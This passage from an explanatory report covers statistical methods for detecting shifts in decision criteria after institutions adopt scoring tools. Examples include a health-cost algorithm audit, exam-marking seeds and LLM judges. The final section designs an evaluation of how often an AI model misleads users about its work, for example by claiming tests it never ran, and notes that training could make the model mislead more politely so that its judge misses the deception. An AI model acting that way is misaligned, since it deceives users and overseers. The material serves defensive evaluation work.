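To test for criterion drift, an institution has to compare decisions made with the tool to decisions made without it, and describe the cases in both groups in the same terms. In most of the eight case studies, investigators had to reconstruct one side of that comparison afterwards. An institution that hasn't adopted its tool yet can collect evidence about its decisions without the tool before it does.

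### Records to keep before the tool arrives

The institution should first write down which criteria its decisions ought to follow and roughly how much each should count. If it waits, staff may come to believe they had always wanted whatever the tool measures.

The institution also needs a set of cases it decided without the tool. For each case, it should keep the file as the official saw it, the decision, and a reference judgment on each criterion. Reference judgments are hard to collect later because after a few years most of the staff may have learned the job using the tool.

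The records should include information that the tool ignores. If a funder's program reads only the proposal, the funder should still keep applicants' replies to reviewers, or nobody will be able to show later that the replies stopped affecting decisions. Once the tool is running, the institution should also log the tool's output and version for every case, since an update from the supplier can change the weight given to each criterion as much as adopting the tool did.

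Exam companies already keep answers from earlier sittings and have raters re-mark them to see whether marking has become stricter or more lenient. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes this method, called "trend scoring". A company can use the same method to compare a scoring program with human raters, or with an upgraded version of the program.

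### Comparing weights with a regression

An analyst can test for changed weights with the kind of regression that revealed the change in recruiters' weights in the Philippines. It includes a tool indicator, which is 1 for cases decided with the tool and 0 for the rest. The products of this indicator and the features of the case are called interactions. For a funder with two criteria, the result might be:

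chance of approval = 38 + 10 × originality + 8 × soundness

+ tool × (−3 − 4 × originality + 3 × soundness)

The chance of approval is again in percentage points and each feature in standard deviations. With the tool, the weight of originality falls from 10 to 6 and the weight of soundness rises from 8 to 11. A proposal one standard deviation above average for originality and one below for soundness has a 40 per cent chance of approval without the tool and 30 per cent with it.

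The −3 is a change in strictness, which makes an average proposal less likely to succeed. The −4 and the 3 are the interactions. If an interaction differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the weight of the corresponding feature has probably changed.

With yes-or-no decisions, a change in the threshold can look like a change in weights. Suppose the funder used to approve half of all proposals and now approves a tenth, and the proposals' total scores follow a bell curve. Every weight, measured in percentage points, then falls by about 56 per cent, because fewer proposals are close to the line. The analyst should therefore check whether the weights have changed relative to each other. In the example, originality lost weight while soundness gained it, which a stricter threshold can't cause.

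An interaction doesn't show why a weight changed. In terms of Green and Chen's two-stage model, officials may have revised their estimate of a risk or become less willing to accept it.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the same regression to compare human and LLM graders, with interactions between the grader and features such as which model wrote the answer. In one of its simulated examples, agreement between graders looks poor on a standard measure but is much higher once the researchers remove each grader's average strictness. The low agreement score alone would not have shown whether the graders valued different things or one group marked lower.

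### Noise in the analyst's measures

The analyst rarely knows how original a proposal really is, and has to use somebody's rating. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between cases, with the rest being noise. In a model with one feature, noise shrinks the estimated weight:

estimated weight = true weight × reliability

| Period | True weight | Reliability of the rating | Estimated weight |
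|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| After the tool | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |

The estimated weight halves although the funder cares about originality exactly as much as before. This could easily happen by accident. If one rating has a reliability of 0.4, the average of six independent ratings has a reliability of 0.8, so an analyst who had six ratings of each old proposal and one of each new proposal would get the figures in the table. (If the analyst rescales the ratings in each period to have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate falls less, from 8.9 to 6.3.)

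With several features, noise in one can also inflate the estimated weight of another. Suppose originality and soundness each have a true weight of 10 and a correlation of 0.5. If the originality rating has a reliability of 0.5 and the soundness rating is perfectly reliable, the regression gives originality a weight of 4.3 and soundness 12.9. An analyst looking for a shift from originality to soundness would wrongly find one.

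If the scores that officials use become noisier, such as when a program gives the panel worse originality scores, real originality loses influence over the decisions, and the analyst should report that as drift. To separate this noise from noise in their own ratings, the analyst needs ratings collected in the same way in both periods, with a second independent rating of some cases in each. The agreement between the two ratings gives an estimate of reliability. To correct the weight in the one-feature model, the analyst divides it by this estimate (8 ÷ 0.8 and 4 ÷ 0.4 are both 10).

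### Changed cases and missing features

The cases being judged may change at the same time as the tool. Suppose a panel gives credit for originality only up to a certain level. If most new applicants exceed that level, originality's estimated weight in a regression will fall, even if the panel would still treat the old applicants as it did before.

Unrecorded features cause a similar problem. Suppose a panel gives originality and good writing a weight of 10 each, but the archive records only originality. Before LLMs, each extra point of originality came with half a point of better writing, so a regression on the archive would estimate originality's weight as 10 + 10 × 0.5 = 15. Once applicants start using LLMs, everyone writes well and the link disappears. The estimate falls to 10, so originality seems to have lost a third of its weight even though the panel's criteria haven't changed.

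The choice of which old cases to re-mark can create a false trend. Donoghue and Sgammato give an example in which answers are marked 1 or 2, and the second mark is equally likely to be either, whatever the first was. If 90 of the 100 chosen answers originally got a 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 and the new raters look stricter. If 80 of the 100 originally got a 1, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and the same raters look more lenient.

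One way to detect a change in criteria is to take answers that all got the same first mark, and compare their new marks with those a second rater gave when the answers were first marked. In simulations, this method detected real drift well and raised few false alarms, while the usual analysis was misleading.

Random assignment deals with most of these problems, because both groups contain the same mix of cases, even in features that nobody recorded. Where officials can't assign cases at random, they can have two people judge each case, one with the tool and one without.

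### How many cases the comparison needs

Suppose a funder approves 38 per cent of applications and randomly assigns n of them to each arm, one with the tool and one without. The smallest change in a weight that it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting, using the usual 5 per cent significance level, is approximately:

detectable change = 2.8 × √(0.38 × 0.62) × √(2 ÷ n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80 per cent chance. The first square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no decision. The second is needed because the analyst estimates a weight in each arm and subtracts one from the other.

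| Cases in each arm | Detectable change in a weight (points per standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 200 | 13.6 |
| 500 | 8.6 |
| 2,000 | 4.3 |
| 8,000 | 2.1 |

With 2,000 cases in each arm, the funder can reliably detect a change of about 4.3 points or more. If originality started with a weight of 10 points, that weight would have to fall by more than two-fifths for the funder to detect the change reliably. The funder would miss the 4-point loss in the earlier example about a quarter of the time.

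Real studies usually need more cases than this. If originality and soundness have a correlation of 0.6, the smallest detectable change rises from 4.3 to 5.4 points, because their effects are harder to separate. The number of officials matters too, since 2,000 decisions by five people may mostly reflect those five people's habits. A small institution that finds no significant interaction has therefore learned little, and it should publish the range of changes its data can't rule out.

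### A health score checked against illness

An analyst with an independent measure of the criterion can examine a tool without a before-and-after comparison. The best-known audit of this kind, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), studied a commercial program that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type covered about 200 million people a year.

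The stated aim was to find patients with complex health needs. The program used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically for the scheme. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the program prompted their doctors to consider enrolling them.

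Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They first compared the scores with costs and found the program accurate for both groups, so an audit that checked only costs would have passed it. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

They then compared the scores with how ill patients were. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure among Black patients than among White patients with the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share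 of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The cause was the use of cost as a proxy for illness. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of barriers to getting care, lower trust in doctors and the way some doctors treated them. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how ill they were.

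To confirm this, the researchers trained three models on the same kind of data and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients that each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
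| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models predicted all the outcomes reasonably well, so a buyer comparing accuracy could have justified choosing any of them. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

Doctors' discretion corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who entered the scheme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Drawing the same number of patients at random from each score level would have given 18.3 per cent, and chance could explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have given 26.9 per cent. These simulations leave out much that affects enrolment, including administrative rules and what doctors knew about their patients.

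The audit shows that cost was a poor stand-in for illness. It does not show that selection got worse when the hospital started using the program, because the hospital's earlier choices might have been worse. Illness is also an imperfect measure of who would benefit from extra nursing. Recorded diagnoses depend partly on seeing a doctor, which probably made the gap look smaller than it was.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

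Two New York state departments quickly wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the program, telling it to stop using the program or provide evidence against the study (Fierce Healthcare, *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*). UnitedHealth had welcomed the study's "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well, but that did not answer the criticism. The company had also noted that doctors' knowledge was supposed to matter more than the score. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) later set out four steps for organisations to audit their own algorithms, based on work with dozens of healthcare providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators.

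### Human standards that move

Reference judgments can change too. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one idea based on a published paper. The paper-based idea was the same in both rounds, but participants didn't know it would return. They scored every idea on eight criteria and for overall quality, giving 7,938 ratings in all.

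After the first round, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an LLM evaluator to match the participants' ratings and used it to choose AI ideas for the second. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a scale of 0 to 10, but the score for the idea repeated unchanged in both rounds rose by 0.44 points. After subtracting each participant's change on the repeated idea, the researchers found a change of −0.16 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

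The rise for the repeated idea could be due to chance, since its interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01 and so includes zero. The study is therefore weak evidence that researchers as a group became more generous, and better evidence that individuals are inconsistent. The overall score had a reliability of 0.59, and one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points for anyone to be confident that the change was real.

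Zhang and colleagues also ran the interaction regression with the round in place of the tool, and found no significant change in any of the eight weights. That is reassuring, but the repeated ratings were much noisier for some criteria than for others. Agreement between a participant's two ratings was 0.60 for originality and 0.28 for clarity (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the estimated weights probably understate the influence of clarity more than that of originality.

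Human standards do not always change much. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from Measurement Incorporated, reports that essay raters in a large testing programme became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on pupils' scores was less than one point, on tests whose scores spanned more than 400 points. These were trained raters using a fixed scale, whereas the Duke researchers were judging half-formed ideas.

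An institution can't know in advance how much its staff's criteria will change, so it needs a concurrent control, a group of cases that staff continue to judge without the tool during the same months. If the weight staff give to originality falls from 10 to 6 in offices with the tool and from 10 to 8 in offices without it, only 2 points of the 4-point drop are plausibly due to the tool.

The extra subtraction adds noise. With 2,000 cases in each of the four groups, the smallest detectable change rises from 4.3 to 6.1 points. Random assignment avoids the added noise because the two arms start out alike, so the analyst can skip the earlier period.

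### Expert panels, rewritten cases and planted cases

Smaller institutions may never have thousands of cases, and even large ones may want an answer sooner. Three other methods need fewer cases.

| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind expert panel | Whether decisions match qualified judgment | Blind spots that the experts share, facts missing from the file, rare failures |
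| Rewriting test | How much one feature changes the score | Features nobody thought to vary, and how people use the score |
| Planted cases | Whether the working process reaches a known answer | New kinds of case, and mistakes in the "known" answer |

A blind panel of experts is the most direct check, as the maintainers' review of AI-written code showed. But experts disagree with each other, so the panel should also rate some cases that everyone already accepts as good. Only the human-written patches in the maintainers' review showed how often they rejected acceptable work. A panel that reads the same file as the tool can't notice what the file leaves out. Experts trained on the same narrow rubric may also agree with the tool for the wrong reason.

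Rewriting tests, like the ones that made answers sarcastic before LLM judges scored them or that reworded peer reviews, show cause and effect more clearly. The investigator changes one feature, keeps everything else the same and looks at the score. Keeping everything else the same is difficult, because a politer answer is often longer too. The method also tests the tool in isolation, and an LLM judge's bias toward polite answers matters less if someone reads every transcript before acting on the score.

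Social scientists extend the idea to whole institutions with audit studies. *The Illusion of Fairness* (2025) explains that researchers in these studies send out fictitious "testers", such as résumés, emails or actors posing as patients. An audit study tests the people and the software together, but only in the early stages of a decision, since a fictitious applicant can't start work.

School exams in England use planted cases on a large scale. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016), a report for the exams regulator Ofqual, describes how senior examiners choose some real answers before marking begins and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The exam board then mixes these "seeds" into the answers that examiners mark on screen. Seeds typically make up about 5 per cent of an examiner's work, and the examiner doesn't know which answers they are. Examiners whose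 marks differ too much from the definitive ones may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking.

In 2015, physics examiners matched the definitive mark on about 95 per cent of 2.2 million seeds. They were one mark too harsh 52,427 times and one mark too generous 50,338 times. Rhead and colleagues conclude that the marking did not tend to be either harsh or generous. Ofqual's follow-up, also called *Marking consistency metrics*, found that consistency was roughly stable between 2013 and 2017.

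Errors can balance even when the weight given to a criterion has changed. If examiners added a mark for neat handwriting and took one off for a scrawl, the totals could look just as even. To detect that, the board would have to plant pairs of answers with the same content in different handwriting.

The value of seeds also depends on who chooses and marks them. Rhead and colleagues warn that perfect agreement may just mean that the seeds were blank answers. *Which is better*, an article from Cambridge Assessment, notes that the whole system assumes the senior examiner's mark is right. If senior examiners began to reward length over argument, seeding would train everyone else to do the same. An institution should therefore keep some seeds that were judged before the tool came into use.

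### A plan for an alignment evaluation

Suppose an AI company wants to know how often its model misleads users about work it has done, for instance by reporting a test that it never ran. The company has an LLM judge and can afford 200 expert ratings for each release. It could combine the methods as follows:

1. Before running the judge, staff write down what counts as misleading. For each of 1,000 transcripts, they record five features: false claims (checked against a log of what the model did), failures that the model admitted, length, politeness and how confident the model sounded.
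2. The judge scores every transcript for honesty from 1 to 10 and marks it as misleading or not.
3. The company picks 200 of the 1,000 at random. Experts rate them on the same scale, with access to the log but not to the judge's scores. A second expert rates 50 of them, to measure reliability.
4. Staff add 60 planted transcripts that contain known deceptions.
5. Another model rewrites 200 transcripts to make them politer without changing any facts. Staff check a sample, and the judge scores the new versions.
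6. At the next release, the company repeats the process with 1,000 new transcripts. The experts' 200 then include 40 old ones, which they rate again without knowing it. If the company has changed the judge, both judges score the old 1,000 as well.

To compare weights, the analyst subtracts the experts' score from the judge's for each of the 200 transcripts and runs a regression on the difference:

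judge − experts = d₀ + d₁ × false claims + d₂ × admitted failures + d₃ × length + d₄ × politeness + d₅ × confidence

This is a simpler form of the interaction regression, which we can use because both graders scored the same transcripts. If each feature is measured in standard deviations from its average, d₀ is the difference in strictness and the other d's are differences in weight. For example, if d₄ is 0.7, a transcript that is one standard deviation more polite gains 0.7 points more from the judge than from the experts.

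If the differences between judge and experts have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, 200 transcripts are enough to measure each d to within about 0.2 points. The company can then borrow an idea that Dubois and colleagues recommend, a zone of differences too small to matter in practice. Here the zone could run from −0.5 to 0.5, with a review unless the whole 95 per cent confidence interval is inside it. A judge with the same weights as the experts would trigger a needless review about 3 per cent of the time across the five features, while a real difference of 0.5 in one of them would slip through only 2.5 per cent of the time. (Correlated features would make the intervals wider and reviews more frequent.)

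The other thresholds in the table are examples too. The company should fix its own before anyone sees a score.

| Check | Trigger for review |
|---|---|
| Weights | The interval for any of d₁ to d₅ extends beyond ±0.5 |
| Strictness | d₀ has moved by more than 0.5 since the last release |
| Misses | The judge flags fewer than 80% of the transcripts that experts found misleading |
| Politer rewrites | The average score changes by more than 0.5 |
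| Planted deceptions | The judge misses any of the 60 |
| Experts' own standard | Their average for the 40 repeated transcripts moves by more than 1 point |

The last threshold is loose because people are inconsistent. If the company's experts vary as much as the Duke researchers did, 40 repeats can reliably detect only shifts of about a point or more. The planted deceptions are needed because a random sample of 200 may contain very few examples of rare behaviour. If the judge catches all 60, its miss rate for deceptions of that kind is probably below 5 per cent.

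Now suppose the experts find 40 of the 200 transcripts misleading. The judge flags 28 of those 40, or 70 per cent, and correctly passes 144 of the other 160, or 90 per cent. The first figure triggers a review. Across all 1,000 transcripts, the judge flags 220. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that corrects such a figure for the judge's mistakes:

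true rate = (share flagged + share of honest transcripts passed − 1) ÷ (share of misleading transcripts caught + share of honest transcripts passed − 1)

= (0.22 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20

Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 human labels, the same numbers as here. Confidence intervals based on the judge's raw score almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

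The corrected estimate is 20 per cent, plus or minus about 9 points. The experts' 200 ratings alone also give 20 per cent, with a smaller margin of about 5.5 points. Similarly, Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on votes from Chatbot Arena and found none accurate enough for the corrected score to improve on human ratings alone. The company should therefore use the experts' figure as its headline, and use the judge mainly to find transcripts worth reading and to follow changes between expert rounds.

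At the next release, the judge flags only 160 of 1,000 transcripts. If its error rates are unchanged, the formula gives (0.16 − 0.10) ÷ 0.60, or 10 per cent, and the model misleads users half as often as before. But training may have taught the model to mislead more politely, and the judge may be less likely to flag misleading answers when they are polite. If it now catches only 40 per cent of misleading transcripts, the formula gives (0.16 − 0.10) ÷ 0.30, or 20 per cent, and the model has not improved.

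The company can't tell these two possibilities apart from the judge's scores, even after correcting them with last year's ratings. Lee and colleagues adopted the correction formula, which dates from 1978, because it still works when misleading transcripts become more or less common, while several other corrections become biased. But it works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, so the company needs new expert ratings at every release, even if neither the judge nor the rubric has changed.

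When a check triggers a review, staff should read the transcripts behind it before the company trains on the scores or cites them in a decision to release the model. If the judge is at fault, they can replace it or change its instructions. If the experts have changed their minds about what counts as misleading, perhaps for good reasons, the company should rewrite the rubric openly and have the experts re-rate some of the old transcripts under it, so that it can compare the two releases by the same standard.
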